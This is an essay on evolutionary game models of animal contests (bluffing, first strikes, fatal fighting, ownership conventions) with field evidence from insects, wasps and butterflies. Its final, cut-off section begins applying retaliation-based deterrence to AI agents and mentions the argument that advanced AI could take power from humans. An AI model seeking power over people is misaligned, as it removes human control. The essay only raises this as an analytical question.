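If looking strong wins contests, selection should favour animals that look stronger than they are. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a mutant with a feature, such as a mane, that makes it look one size larger. If the mutant behaves according to its true size, it can always spread. It never gets into a dangerous fight, because any opponent it is willing to fight sees a larger animal and retreats.

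In this model, the ability to see through manes can hurt an animal as well as help it. With V = 10 and C = 50, an animal that perceives true size gains 1 point on average when two rivals look equal but aren't, and loses 4 points when they look unequal but are equal. It loses in the second case because it treats the contest as even and risks a fight, while other animals settle the contest by appearance. If both kinds of contest are equally common, perceptive animals can spread only when C is less than twice V. Bluffing can therefore persist where fights are very dangerous, even if animals could evolve to detect it.

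Bluffing sometimes leaves the ranking of rivals by apparent size unchanged. Fallow deer bucks lengthen their vocal tracts by 52% on average when they call, which may make them sound larger. According to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*, the lowest resonances a buck can produce still accurately indicate his size. If every buck stretches his vocal tract as far as his body allows, the larger bucks will sound larger.

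In other species the weakest animals bluff successfully. Mantis shrimps live in cavities in coral rubble and threaten intruders with their claw-like limbs. A shrimp that has just moulted can't fight at all, yet it threatens more often than one with a hard shell, and often drives away an intruder that would easily beat it. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes a model of this behaviour in which a threat exposes the shrimp to worse injury if a stronger opponent attacks anyway. In the stable population, the strongest and weakest residents threaten, while those in between don't. The strongest threaten because they run little risk. The weakest threaten despite the high risk because they have no other way of keeping the cavity, and so gain most when a threat succeeds.

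An intruder can't see whether a resident has recently moulted, and some of the residents that threaten are the strongest in the population. A defender that can't retaliate can therefore still deter an attack, as long as enough of the threats are real and intruders can't check them.

### Whether animals compare themselves with their rivals

A fight between unequal rivals can be short even if neither animal knows anything about the other. The loser decides when a contest ends, and in an unequal pair the loser is usually a weak animal, which tires early. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* credits Taylor and Elwood with showing that biologists had been wrong for years to treat these short fights as proof that the animals had compared strengths.

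Male damselflies may settle territorial contests without assessing each other's strength. They compete in long flights, and the fatter male usually wins, though neither can see the other's fat. American Scientist describes a model in which each male will spend up to the same proportion of his fat reserves, so the thinner male always reaches his limit first. The evidence from real damselflies was inconclusive. In long contests, the loser's remaining fat explained 29% of the variation in duration, and the difference between the rivals explained 14%.

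Taylor and Elwood proposed examining separately how the winner's strength and the loser's strength relate to contest length. If each animal follows only its own limit, stronger losers should hold out longer, and the winner's strength should make no difference. If animals compare their strength with their opponent's, stronger losers should still hold out longer, but contests should be shorter when the winner is stronger. That pattern could also arise without any comparison, because a stronger opponent inflicts more damage and so brings the loser to its limit sooner.

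Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined results from 36 species. They found that animals were less likely to compare their strength with a rival's in species that use weapons on each other. They had expected the opposite, because a weak animal has most to gain by avoiding such fights. In the 22 species with weapons, stronger losers held out longer, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect, which suggests that most of these animals give up when they reach their own limits. Among the 14 species with less dangerous contests, five seemed to compare, five seemed not to, and four fitted neither pattern.

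Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons evolve where losers have little chance of breeding, so an animal has reason to fight to its limit whoever its opponent is. Animals may also be unable to gather information while grappling. Some species compare themselves with rivals during displays, then fight to their own limits once they make contact, which might reconcile these results with the evidence from red deer. The results also varied greatly between samples, so the average is weak evidence about any one species.

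Elsewhere there is stronger evidence that animals compare their own strength with a rival's. Male dung flies struggle over females, and *Dung fly struggles* found that struggles between two small males did not differ significantly in duration from those between two large males, although both differed from struggles between a large and a small male. If each male gave up at a limit set by his own size, struggles between two small males should have differed in duration from those between two large ones. *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* studied displays without contact, which do too little harm for accumulated damage to explain why an animal withdraws. But groups may behave differently from individuals. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* concludes that mongoose groups judge by their own strength when they meet a rival group.

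Deterrence depends partly on whether attackers compare their own strength with their opponents'. An attacker that knows only its own strength can't single out weak victims. It also can't recognise the opponents most able to hurt it, so it will start some fights that a better-informed animal would avoid.

### Peace on the stronger animal's terms

When animals know who is stronger and the weaker gives way, they avoid dangerous fights as completely as a population of retaliators does, and their average payoff is the same. But the stronger animal gets the whole prize. An animal smaller than all its neighbours loses every contest and can't improve its position by fighting back.

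Animals can also infer strength from past contests. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* (Doi and Nakamaru, 2023) simulates individuals of unequal strength that play the hawk-dove game and remember some of the results. Some strategies use only earlier contests with the same opponent. Others use *transitive inference*: if B has beaten A and C has beaten B, A treats C as stronger without having fought it.

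Doi and Nakamaru report from earlier work that accurate knowledge of an opponent's strength is most useful when C is only slightly larger than V, because fights are then fairly common. When C is much larger, strategies that establish a ranking quickly do better, even though the ranking may not match true strength, because agreeing on who will yield matters more than having the weaker animal yield.

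### When fighting ability itself evolves

All these models take differences in strength as given. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* instead lets fighting ability evolve along with the tendency to escalate. Ability affects both an animal's chance of winning and how badly it suffers when it loses. The model tests whether a mutant with slightly more or less ability could spread in a population where most animals have the same ability.

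Its main result follows from the hawk-dove formula. The stable share of hawks is V/C, so that share multiplied by C, the cost of losing, always equals V. If evolution raises C from 50 to 100, the share of hawks falls from 20% to 10%. The risk a hawk faces, which is the chance of meeting another hawk times the cost of losing to it, stays the same, so evolution doesn't minimise this risk. The population as a whole does benefit, because dangerous fights fall from 4% of contests to 1%, and the average loss to injury falls from 2 points per contest to 1.

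In the paper's worked example, ability is a quality like boldness, which helps in moderation but becomes recklessness in excess. Ability runs from 0 to 1, and an animal's chance of winning is its share of the two opponents' combined ability. Above one half, more ability still raises the chance of winning but also makes defeats more damaging. The two effects balance at an ability of 5/8, where a slightly stronger mutant has no advantage. At that ability, with V = 1 and C = 4, a quarter of the population are hawks.

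Equal strength can last in this example because extra ability makes defeats worse as well as making wins more likely. If it only raised the chance of winning, stronger mutants would keep spreading until ability reached its upper limit. Animals would then be equally strong again, but until then each new mutant would meet mostly weaker opponents, whose retaliation would deter it less.

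## High stakes and decisive first blows: when fighting to the death evolves

Retaliation deters poorly when the attacker is much stronger than its target. It can also fail between equals if the attacker disables its target before the target hits back, or if the attacker has little to lose from an injury. Maynard Smith and Price recognised both possibilities in 1973 and named two changes to their simulation that would make hawk the best strategy.

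### Two changes to the 1973 simulation

One change raises the chance that a dangerous move seriously injures the opponent from 10% to 90%. Call this chance q. The animal that strikes first wins at once with probability q. If it fails and its opponent's reply also fails, the fight is back where it started. Its overall chance of winning, P, therefore satisfies

P = q + (1 − q)²P, which gives P = 1/(2 − q).

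Raising q from 0.10 to 0.90 increases the first striker's chance of winning from 53% to 91%. A hawk among retaliators always strikes first, so it would win about ten fights out of eleven, gaining the 60-point prize and nearly the full time bonus each time, and lose 100 points in the other. Its average would be about 64 points, more than twice the 29 that retaliators average in peaceful contests with each other.

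Maynard Smith and Price wrote that this change would favour "Pre-emptive Strike" policies and make hawk an ESS. Under the rules of their simulation, hawk would be an ESS only with a further change that let the first blow injure doves too. Doves in the simulation always escape serious injury, so a dove would still earn about 19.5 against a hawk, while two hawks would average about −10 against each other. Hawks would displace the retaliators, but doves could still invade. If the first blow could also injure doves, running away would no longer be safe, and a dove would average about −88 against a hawk.

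The other change scores retreating unhurt at −100 points, the same as a serious injury. This represents a species in which a male fights once in his life and his reproductive success depends entirely on the result. The loser of a peaceful contest between two retaliators now loses 100 points, so their average drops from 29 to −21. A hawk that attacks a retaliator still averages −18.1, because neither animal ever retreats unhurt from that fight, so attacking is now slightly better than displaying. A dove that runs from a hawk averages about −80, compared with −19.5 for a hawk that fights one.

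Maynard Smith and Price also described the opposite case, a long-lived species with many chances to mate, in which an animal loses 500 points for a serious injury and none for retreating unhurt. A hawk among retaliators would then average roughly −200 points, and selection would favour caution even more strongly than in the original simulation.

### The first-strike threshold

The three-strategy game gives a simple condition for when a first strike pays. Suppose that an attack disables a retaliator before it can answer with probability s. If the strike fails, the two fight on equal terms. The attacker then averages

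sV + (1 − s)(V − C)/2,

compared with V/2 from sharing. Multiplying both by 2 and simplifying shows that attacking is better when

**s > C/(V + C).**

With V = 10 and C = 50, the threshold is 0.83. An attacker that disables its target half the time averages −5, compared with 5 from sharing, while one that succeeds nine times in ten averages 7.

The threshold matches the share of doves that lets hawks invade a population of retaliators, because a retaliator disabled before it can fight back is no more dangerous to the attacker than a dove. Doves and disabled retaliators both count toward the threshold, so if half the population are doves, a first strike needs to disable only two thirds of the retaliators for attacking to be worthwhile.

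The threshold is somewhat higher if the animals take turns striking, because a retaliator that survives the first blow gets the next one. The chance of injury per blow must then exceed 2C/(2C + V), which is 0.91 in the running example. The threshold is 0.77 with the 1973 simulation's values of 60 for the prize and a loss of 100 for injury, ignoring scratches and time bonuses. The original injury chance of 0.10 was far below this threshold, and the proposed 0.90 is well above it.

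More dangerous weapons can therefore either strengthen or weaken deterrence. If they make wounds worse without making the first blow more decisive, C rises and a first strike must succeed more often to be worthwhile, 98% of the time at C = 500. But a weapon that kills instantly also raises s, possibly past the threshold.

Even a perfect first strike doesn't make every animal fight. If doves can still get away, the retaliators disappear and the population returns to the hawk-dove mixture. For almost every animal to fight, losing a fight must be hardly worse than walking away.

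### Fighting without a future

Enquist and Leimar studied that condition in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990). They extended their sequential assessment game, in which two animals gradually learn which is stronger, so that fights could end in death as well as surrender. One important influence on how an animal should fight was the value of the contested resource relative to the value of the animal's future.

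A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose an animal faces an opponent that will fight to the end, and let F be the reproductive success it can expect later if it survives. If it leaves, it keeps F. If it fights, it wins with probability x and then has both V and F, but otherwise it dies and has nothing. Fighting is better when

x(V + F) > F, or **x > F/(V + F).**

An animal whose future is worth 50 should fight for a prize worth 10 only if it would win at least five times in six. If its future is worth 10, an even chance is enough. If its future is worth 2, it should fight even if it expects to win only one time in five, and if it has no future, it should fight whenever it has any chance of winning.

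This also explains why assessing an opponent becomes less useful when the stakes are high. A weaker stag that hears a rival roar can leave and try again elsewhere, but an animal with nowhere else to breed gains nothing by learning that its opponent is stronger. Moore (2008), writing on fig wasps, notes that animals should evolve to fight without assessing their opponents when they risk a great deal for a very valuable resource.

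### Honeybee queens

When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with a swarm and the remaining workers rear ten or twenty new queens, at most one of which can inherit the nest. Leimar and McNamara use these queens as their example of contestants that fight to the death because the loser has no future, even though they are likely to be relatives.

The queens' sting is also decisive. The first queen to sting the other wins, according to the reference page *queen fighting*, which draws partly on a 2001 study of queen duels. Fights last from five seconds to fifteen minutes, and the stung queen is usually paralysed and dies within about fifteen minutes. The long fights suggest that the queen that attacks first does not always sting first, and a decisive blow helps the attacker only if the defender is less likely to land it.

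Some queens kill rivals before they can fight back. Gilley and Tarpy (2005), in *Three mechanisms of queen elimination in swarming honey bee colonies*, studied 13 observation hives. In some colonies, the first queen to emerge destroyed all her rivals while they were still in their cells. In others, queens fought duels and some left with secondary swarms. Workers influenced the outcome but didn't kill queens themselves.

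Secondary swarms complicate the claim that a queen must win or die, because a queen that leaves with one may found her own colony. How often she can do so depends partly on whether enough workers can go with her. Queens are still a good example of contestants with very few alternatives, but more of them might survive than could inherit the original nest.

### Fig wasps

Many male fig wasps hatch without wings inside a fig, mate with the females there and never leave. In some species these males have armoured bodies and huge mandibles that can cut off a rival's head, while in others they have no special weapons and hardly fight. Biologists have used these differences to test what makes fighting more severe.

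One comparison covered 25 species of fig wasp from seven kinds of Malaysian fig. Researchers collected nearly ripe fruit, waited for the wasps to emerge, and scored each male's injuries from 0 to 8. A lost antenna counted as half a point and a lost head as 8. Across species, the average score ranged from 0.05 to 5.5, and the share of males with the worst injuries from under 1% to 48%.

If the prospect of future matings restrains fighting, males should fight less where many females develop in each fig, because a male that loses one female can still mate with others. The average number of females per fig ranged from 1.7 to 574.5 across species. After allowing for shared ancestry, injuries were less severe in species with more females (P = 0.03). The number of females accounted for 28% of the variation in average injury. The proportion of males with the worst injuries followed the same pattern,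 but the evidence was weaker (P = 0.10).

The researchers found no sign that closely related males fought less. This bears on a 1973 argument by Maynard Smith and Price, who expected species with extremely dangerous weapons to be rare because an animal with such weapons might kill its own relatives. West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* why that reasoning fails inside a fig. A male that spares his brother helps him win more matings, but the brother wins them from the other males in the fig, who on average are related just as closely, so the family gains nothing.

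The relatedness estimates came from the proportion of males in each species rather than from genetic tests, so they could have missed a weak effect. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that kinship generally prevents deadly fighting. Biologists have also found brothers fighting among pollinating fig wasps, which they had long thought peaceful, and concluded that such fighting evolved at least four times.

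### Nematodes and spiders

Comparisons between species can mislead because species differ in more than their mating opportunities. The parasitic worm *Steinernema longicaudum* allows a comparison within one species. A few worms invade an insect, and their descendants breed inside the carcass for several generations. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that when researchers paired males of the invading kind in a drop of insect blood, one killed the other in more than half of the pairs. There was little sign of killing among males of the kind that develops inside the carcass.

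An invading male has few rivals, and the carcass can produce up to 300,000 worms, so a male that kills those rivals can father a very large number of offspring. A male in a later generation would have to defeat many more rivals for the same reward. This contrast supports the idea that the stakes determine how dangerously animals fight, but it suggests that the number of rivals matters as well as the loser's future prospects. *Phylogeography of lethal male fighting in a social spider mite* also lists few encounters with rivals as an explanation for lethal fighting, separate from the high value of each mating and differences in relatedness.

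Male bowl and doily spiders fall between the extremes, since some of their fights end in death and others when one male gives up. They rarely eat and compete only for females. In *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider (Frontinella Pyramitela)*, Austad sterilised some males with X-rays and mated each female with one sterile and one normal male. The first male fertilised essentially all of her eggs, even when the second replaced him immediately after mating. A female is therefore extremely valuable to males until she mates, after which she is worth almost nothing to a newcomer.

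Austad also staged fights between males while varying their relative strength and the value of the female to each. The stronger male won when she was equally valuable to both, and fights lasted longer when the two were closer in strength. Between equally strong males, the one with more to gain won. Leimar, Austad and Enquist later fitted the sequential assessment game to data on spider fights, including whether each fight ended in lethal injury or surrender. Leimar and McNamara count this as a success for the theory. Fitting a model is a weaker test than predicting new fights, since researchers choose the model's numbers to match the data. Still, a model that treated death as an accident would give no reason to expect deaths to depend on the value of the female.

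Deadly weapons alone don't make fights deadly. Mantis shrimps can kill with their blows, yet they seem to trade blows to assess each other before one leaves, according to *Mantis shrimp size each other up before giving up a fight* (2018).

### Retaliation or the value of the future?

Fifty years after the original paper, Leimar and McNamara concluded that biologists have essentially resolved when to expect dangerous fighting. Such fighting evolves where animals have little chance of reproducing beyond the present contest. They wrote that threats of retaliation are not crucial and that "the life-history context determines the cost of fighting". An animal's *life history* is its pattern of survival and reproduction, including how many chances to breed it can expect.

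They find further support in the evolution of weapons. According to a review by Emlen that they cite, weapons tend to start out small and very dangerous, like short, sharp horns or fangs. Later forms are often larger and more complex, and rivals use them to judge one another. In species with deadly contests, weapons have instead evolved to damage or kill, as with the stings of honeybee queens and the mandibles of male fig wasps.

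There is strong evidence that retaliation alone is not enough to deter attacks. Honeybee queens and armed fig wasps can hit back, but their rivals attack them anyway. Higher stakes, rather than differences in how readily victims retaliate, explain why injuries are worse in figs with fewer females.

But a valuable future doesn't stop an animal from attacking others that never fight. A hawk gains by attacking doves, however much a wound would reduce its later success, because doves never wound it. If C, the harm from a wound, rises to 500 in the hawk-dove game, only 2% of animals are hawks and only one contest in 2,500 becomes a dangerous fight. Hawks still chase off doves in about 4% of contests. Long lives make fighting rare in that population because opponents that fight back can wound a hawk.

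The first-strike calculation makes it possible to put the two explanations together. An attacker gains, compared with sharing,

**[sV − (1 − s)C]/2.**

Here C is what an injured loser suffers beyond what it would lose by retreating unhurt. If defeat means death, C is the value of the animal's future. The chance that the target can still hit back is 1 − s. Deterrence depends on the product of the two, so it disappears if either is zero. For V = 10, the attacker's gain or loss is:

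| What a defeated attacker loses (C) | Target always hits back | Attack disables target half the time | Attack disables target 90% of the time | Target never hits back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −250 | −122.5 | −20.5 | +5 |
| 50 | −25 | −10 | +2 | +5 |
| 10 | −5 | 0 | +4 | +5 |
| 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +5 |

Retaliation restrains only attackers whose future is worth protecting, because even certain retaliation gives an animal with nothing to lose no reason to hold back. An animal with a great deal to lose should avoid attacking even if its target has only a one in ten chance of hitting back.

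Maynard Smith and Price came close to saying this, since their example of an animal that fights only once in its life is the case where C is zero. The 2023 conclusion is best read as correcting their emphasis on retaliation. It identifies what differs most between violent and peaceful species, while the 1973 model explains how a valuable future can keep an animal from attacking.

The field evidence can't show how much retaliation contributes among long-lived animals, because most of the deadly cases involve animals with almost no future, for which C is very small. Measuring the effect of retaliation separately would require varying whether opponents can hit back while keeping the attacker's prospects the same.

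Those prospects also depend on how a population settles its contests. An animal that is smaller than all its rivals may survive by always giving way, but it will leave no offspring if only winners breed. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that if contests largely determine who reproduces, selection will not favour respect for a difference that always makes the same individual lose. A rule that avoids fights by always favouring the same animals can leave the others with so little to lose that they fight anyway, which Grafen called the "desperado effect".

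## Respect for ownership: the bourgeois strategy

Ownership, unlike size, can change hands, so an animal that intrudes on one site may later own another. If intruders always give way to owners, contests end without a fight and most animals win some of them. Maynard Smith and Parker showed in 1976 that this rule can be stable even if owners are no stronger than intruders and have no more to gain.

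They called a difference that affects neither strength nor stakes an *uncorrelated asymmetry*. They gave no real example, because almost any difference between two animals probably affects strength or stakes at least a little. But if an arbitrary difference can settle contests in theory, biologists don't need to find a large advantage for the owner to explain why intruders leave.

### The hawk-dove-bourgeois game

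An animal that follows the *bourgeois* strategy plays hawk when it is the owner and dove when it is the intruder. The usual assumption, which *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* states explicitly, is that each contestant has an even chance of being the owner, so the payoffs are averages over the two roles. With V = 10 and C = 50, as before, a hawk that meets a bourgeois owner fights for an average payoff of −20, and a hawk that meets a bourgeois intruder takes the whole prize of 10. Its overall average against bourgeois is therefore −5.

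| Payoff to | against hawk | against dove | against bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 (−20) | V (10) | (3V − C)/4 (−5) |
| Dove | 0 (0) | V/2 (5) | V/4 (2.5) |
| Bourgeois | (V − C)/4 (−10) | 3V/4 (7.5) | V/2 (5) |

Two bourgeois animals never fight, because the intruder always gives way to the owner. Each wins when it is the owner, so it averages V/2, or 5. A dove among them earns 2.5. A hawk among them earns (3V − C)/4, which is less than V/2 when V < C, so bourgeois is an ESS under that condition.

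The bourgeois strategy can also replace the mixture with 20% hawks. A rare bourgeois animal earns an average of 4 in that population, the same as everyone else. But two bourgeois animals average 5 when they meet, whereas the residents average only 1 against a bourgeois opponent. Bourgeois animals therefore gain a small advantage as soon as they begin to meet one another. By the time they have taken over, dangerous fights have stopped and the average payoff has risen from 4 to 5.

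Ownership can settle waiting contests too. The average payoff in the war of attrition is 0. But if owners are prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth and intruders leave at once, nobody waits and the average is again V/2.

### Why bourgeois is more stable than retaliator

Retaliators also average 5 among themselves, but doves can drift into their population. Among bourgeois animals, an owner that won't fight gets 5 instead of 10, because it shares its site with an intruder that a bourgeois owner would have driven off. Selection therefore keeps removing such owners, and bourgeois meets the first, stricter condition for an ESS.

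This advantage depends on intruders testing whether the owner will fight. In the matrix, a bourgeois intruder displays first and leaves only if the owner attacks. If intruders left as soon as they saw an owner, an owner that would never fight would keep its site as safely as any other, and unwillingness to fight could spread by drift after all.

Bullies come close to invading a bourgeois population. A bully gets 10 as owner. As intruder it attacks, meets resistance and runs away with 0, so it averages 5, the same as the residents. If attacking an owner carries even a slight risk of a wound, the bully averages less than the residents.

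The bourgeois strategy is peaceful only because owners are willing to fight. An owner challenged by a hawk would do better to leave, so owners, like retaliators, can sustain their threat to fight only while hawks are rare.

Retaliators cannot spread in a bourgeois population, and bourgeois animals cannot spread among retaliators. When a retaliator intrudes on a bourgeois owner, the owner attacks, the retaliator hits back, and the retaliator averages −20. When the retaliator is the owner, it shares and gets 5, so its overall average is −7.5. A bourgeois animal among retaliators also averages −7.5, because the intruders it attacks hit back.

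### The rule in which intruders win

The payoffs don't depend on which animal is the owner. If every owner retreated and every intruder attacked, contests would be just as peaceful, everyone would still average 5, and a hawk would still earn −5. This *anti-bourgeois* strategy is therefore an ESS whenever bourgeois is. Each earns −7.5 against the other, so in a population containing only these two, whichever starts with more than half the animals takes over.

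Yet systematic retreat by owners is extremely rare in nature. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) knew of only two reported cases, one in a social spider and one in captive goldeye, a fish, and they urged caution about the spider case. A model that treats owner retreat and respect for ownership as equally likely is therefore missing something.

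Small differences between the roles may be enough to favour owners. Suppose a site is worth 12 to its owner and 8 to an intruder, and every animal escalates in a fifth of its contests. An owner then averages 5.8 by escalating and 4.8 by displaying, while an intruder averages 2.2 by escalating and 3.2 by displaying. Selection therefore moves the population towards the bourgeois strategy, although the reverse rule would also be stable once established. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) notes a similar result for animals that learn from experience.

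Another explanation is that the reverse rule would keep everyone moving, because an intruder that takes a site becomes its owner and must surrender it to the next visitor. Maynard Smith argued that such a population would have no time left for breeding. That would be bad for the population, but it doesn't make the rule unstable, because an owner that refused to leave would have to fight every visitor, while one that left could soon take another site. In Kokko and colleagues' model, the reverse rule is stable when animals without a site live long and find occupied sites quickly, because an owner then loses little by leaving.

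### The butterflies of Wytham Woods

Nick Davies carried out the most famous experiment on ownership in the summer of 1976, in woods near Oxford. He recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he hadn't read Maynard Smith and Parker's paper. He had wanted to study the territories of a small bird, the pied wagtail, but couldn't catch enough of them.

Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and court passing females. Other males patrol the canopy and sometimes come down. When one enters an occupied sunspot, the two males spiral around each other for a few seconds, then the intruder leaves. Davies first tested whether these flights kept rivals out by catching owners in a net. In every case, a newcomer settled in the empty sunspot and defended it.

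Then he released the original owners. The newcomer won every time, even if it had held the sunspot for only a few minutes and the original owner had held it for hours. This astonished Davies, who had expected the animal with longer experience of the site to win. As a control, he released other owners when their sunspots were empty, and they quickly settled there again. That showed they could still fly and recognise a good site, but not that they could still win a contest.

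In another test, Davies slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot without the first noticing, which was so difficult that he succeeded only five times. When the males discovered each other, they fought far harder than usual, as one would expect if each behaved as the owner. Davies did not record who won because he was so thrilled that he forgot.

### Evidence against a pure convention

Wickman and Wiklund filmed contests in the same species in Sweden (*Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, 1983). The contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days and became shorter later. According to Leimar and McNamara, an owner that returned to its sunspot and found a newcomer there typically won it back after an aerial contest. Under a pure convention, the newcomer should have won, as in Davies's experiment.

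Other researchers suggested that the warmer male wins. A male in a sunspot can heat up while his rival cools in a net, which might explain Davies's result. Davies thought this unlikely because males in the canopy were also in warm sunshine. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested and rejected both explanations in two populations of speckled woods. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males gradually come to hold the sunspots, and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

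Experience of a site also matters. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* reports that, in an outdoor cage with a sunspot two metres square, males that held the sunspot got about twice as many matings as other males. A Bug Blog (2011) summarises a later cage experiment, published in 2010, in which researchers let previously subordinate males meet females. Half of these males then won their contests, and the fights were longer and more intense than those in the control group. The males had apparently learned that the site was worth more, and so persisted longer.

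Less obvious individual differences also affect these contests. In 41 staged contests, more active and exploratory males tended to win, according to *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*. The marks researchers use to tell males apart may also affect who wins. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes a finding that males with a red spot were more likely to win than males with a green one. Davies had marked several hundred butterflies in various colours and later regretted not checking for such an effect.

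Davies now thinks he accepted the idea of an arbitrary convention too quickly. He attributes the brief contests to the abundance of sunspots that summer. Vacancies arose so often that most males from the canopy eventually got one, so a long fight wasn't worthwhile. Where sunspots are scarcer, contests last longer. This could reconcile the English and Swedish results, though nobody has tested it by varying the number of sunspots.

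A more basic objection is that these butterflies may not be fighting at all. They have no weapons, and when Takeuchi (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, nobody had measured what a contest does to the loser. He argues that males can't reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight, so each chases the other in case it is a receptive female, until one gives up and leaves. His explanation would also cover Davies's five long fights if males that have settled in a sunspot chase for longer. If he is right, the speckled wood is a poor test of the hawk-dove game, because there is no dangerous fight for a convention to prevent.

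### Why owners usually win

Owners usually win in many species. Leimar and McNamara conclude that this is mostly because they are better fighters or value the site more. Both differences can arise without any convention. Strong animals are more likely to take a site and keep it, and an owner that has learned where to find food or mates has more to lose by leaving.

John Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed resident pairs of great tits and released them after replacement pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. Contests were most intense after an intermediate period, perhaps because the two pairs then valued the territory about equally. If a pure convention decided these contests, the replacements' chance of winning would not rise gradually with time.

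The value an animal places on a site can change within minutes. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* reports that submissive male crickets become more aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter for only two minutes, and that the effect is strongest after fifteen. Davies saw newcomers win after a few minutes on a site, but this is therefore not enough to show that the animals follow an arbitrary rule.

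Owners can also beat stronger opponents even when intruders don't respect ownership. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports an experiment with an Australian lizard in which smaller residents were more likely to win than larger intruders. But many of the contests escalated to wrestling, whereas an intruder following the bourgeois strategy would have left without fighting.

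Kokko and colleagues object that biologists too readily treat such differences as proof that conventions don't matter. Even where owners are stronger, intruders may also be following a convention of leaving. Researchers often record only contests that turn into fights, which leaves out most of the evidence for such a convention. One study of fighting in a cichlid fish excluded the cases in which the intruder simply retreated, which were 95% of the total. But a retreat isn't always evidence of a convention, since the animal may never have wanted the site.

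### When the population sets the stakes

The simple matrix treats V and C as fixed and the two roles as equally common. In a real population, the value of a site depends on how often intruders challenge its owner, and the value of waiting depends on how many other animals are waiting. Kokko and colleagues built a model in which all of these follow from the animals' own behaviour.

Their population consists of owners, which breed, and *floaters*, which have no site. An owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and every offspring starts life as a floater. Floaters take over sites when owners die. They also visit occupied sites, where they can challenge the owner or leave. If both animals are willing to fight, each wins half the time and the loser may die. Let μ_T and μ_F be the death rates of owners and floaters from causes other than fighting, ν the number of occupied sites each floater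 visits per unit of time, and δ the chance that a loser dies. If owners always fight and floaters challenge on a share y of their visits, the number of floaters per site is

n = (1 − μ_T)/(μ_F + νδy).

In one case that Kokko and colleagues plotted, both death rates are 0.5, the visit rate is ten per unit of time, and losers die in half of their fights. If floaters never challenge, there is one floater per site, and each can expect to wait two units of time for a vacancy. If they challenge on every visit, so many die that there is only one floater for every eleven sites. A survivor that stopped challenging would then expect to wait about 0.18 units for a vacancy.

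A floater that challenges has a 50% chance of taking the site, a 25% chance of dying and a 25% chance of remaining a floater. Challenging is worthwhile only if a floater's expected future reproduction is less than two thirds of an owner's. It is 78% of an owner's when everyone fights, so waiting is better, but only 50% when nobody challenges, so challenging is better. The equations give a stable population in which floaters challenge on 10% of visits and otherwise leave.

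Owners face no such balance. When fighting kills floaters, fewer remain to challenge an owner, so a site becomes more valuable and more worth defending. This difference favours owners even though the model does not make them stronger than floaters.

The reverse rule is stable under some conditions, but populations seldom evolve towards it. Kokko and colleagues chose 1,000 sets of parameter values at random and started each population with everyone fighting. In 592 cases the population evolved full or partial respect for owners, in 398 everyone kept fighting, and in only 10 did it reach the reverse rule. In those 10 cases, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters, which is unrealistic. The proportions depend on the ranges from which the values were drawn, so they are not estimates of how common each outcome is in nature.

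Differences in fighting ability strengthened respect for ownership only moderately. In one example, they reduced challenges from about 40% of encounters to 23%, because 94% of owners were strong fighters, compared with 48% of floaters. The model can also explain Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies. Intruders would always fight, but owners would usually win because strong males had accumulated in the sunspots.

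Partial respect also explains why intruders keep turning up, which would make little sense if they always left. Because some intruders challenge the owner, owners regularly need to be willing to fight.

### Defence as punishment

Fighting intruders may benefit an owner even when it fails to protect the resource. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models intruders that steal part of a resource, such as food on a territory, and can learn how aggressive each owner is. If owners differ in aggressiveness, intruders evolve to avoid the more aggressive ones, which favours more aggressive owners.

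For example, suppose that a thief takes 4 points' worth of food whether or not the owner attacks, and that the owner loses another point by attacking. In a single encounter, attacking only increases the owner's loss. But if intruders steal from a passive owner on 80% of visits and from an aggressive one on 20%, the passive owner loses an average of 3.2 points per visit and the aggressive owner only 1. The attacks work as punishment, so ownership can survive even though no single attack saves any food. Hinsch and Komdeur's model applies to resources that animals can share, not to contests for a whole territory.

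### What the bourgeois strategy requires

The bourgeois strategy depends on both animals agreeing which of them is the owner. Suppose that in a share e of contests each animal believes it is the owner, as in Davies's five trials. They fight, and each averages −20 instead of 5, so the population's average is 5 − 25e. Once e exceeds 4%, animals are worse off on average than in the hawk-dove mixture, which ignores ownership. The rule can persist beyond that point, because an animal that believes it is the owner should still fight until such disputes make up one contest in nine. Above that share, the risk of meeting another "owner" is too high.

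The value of the site, V, must also be lower than the loss from a serious injury, C. If V rose to 60 while C stayed at 50, a hawk in a bourgeois population would average 32.5 and a bourgeois animal 30, so intruders would begin to fight. Intruders may also begin to fight over a site of unchanged value if their alternatives are poor. In Kokko and colleagues' model, respect for ownership fails to evolve when animals without a site die young and rarely find one, because an animal that walks away from one owner may never get another chance to breed.

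## The case that retaliation would restrain AI agents, tested condition by condition

People who expect advanced AI to take power from humans often point out that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees, and that the survival of chimpanzees now depends on what humans do. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions how much a comparison of just two species can prove. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them.

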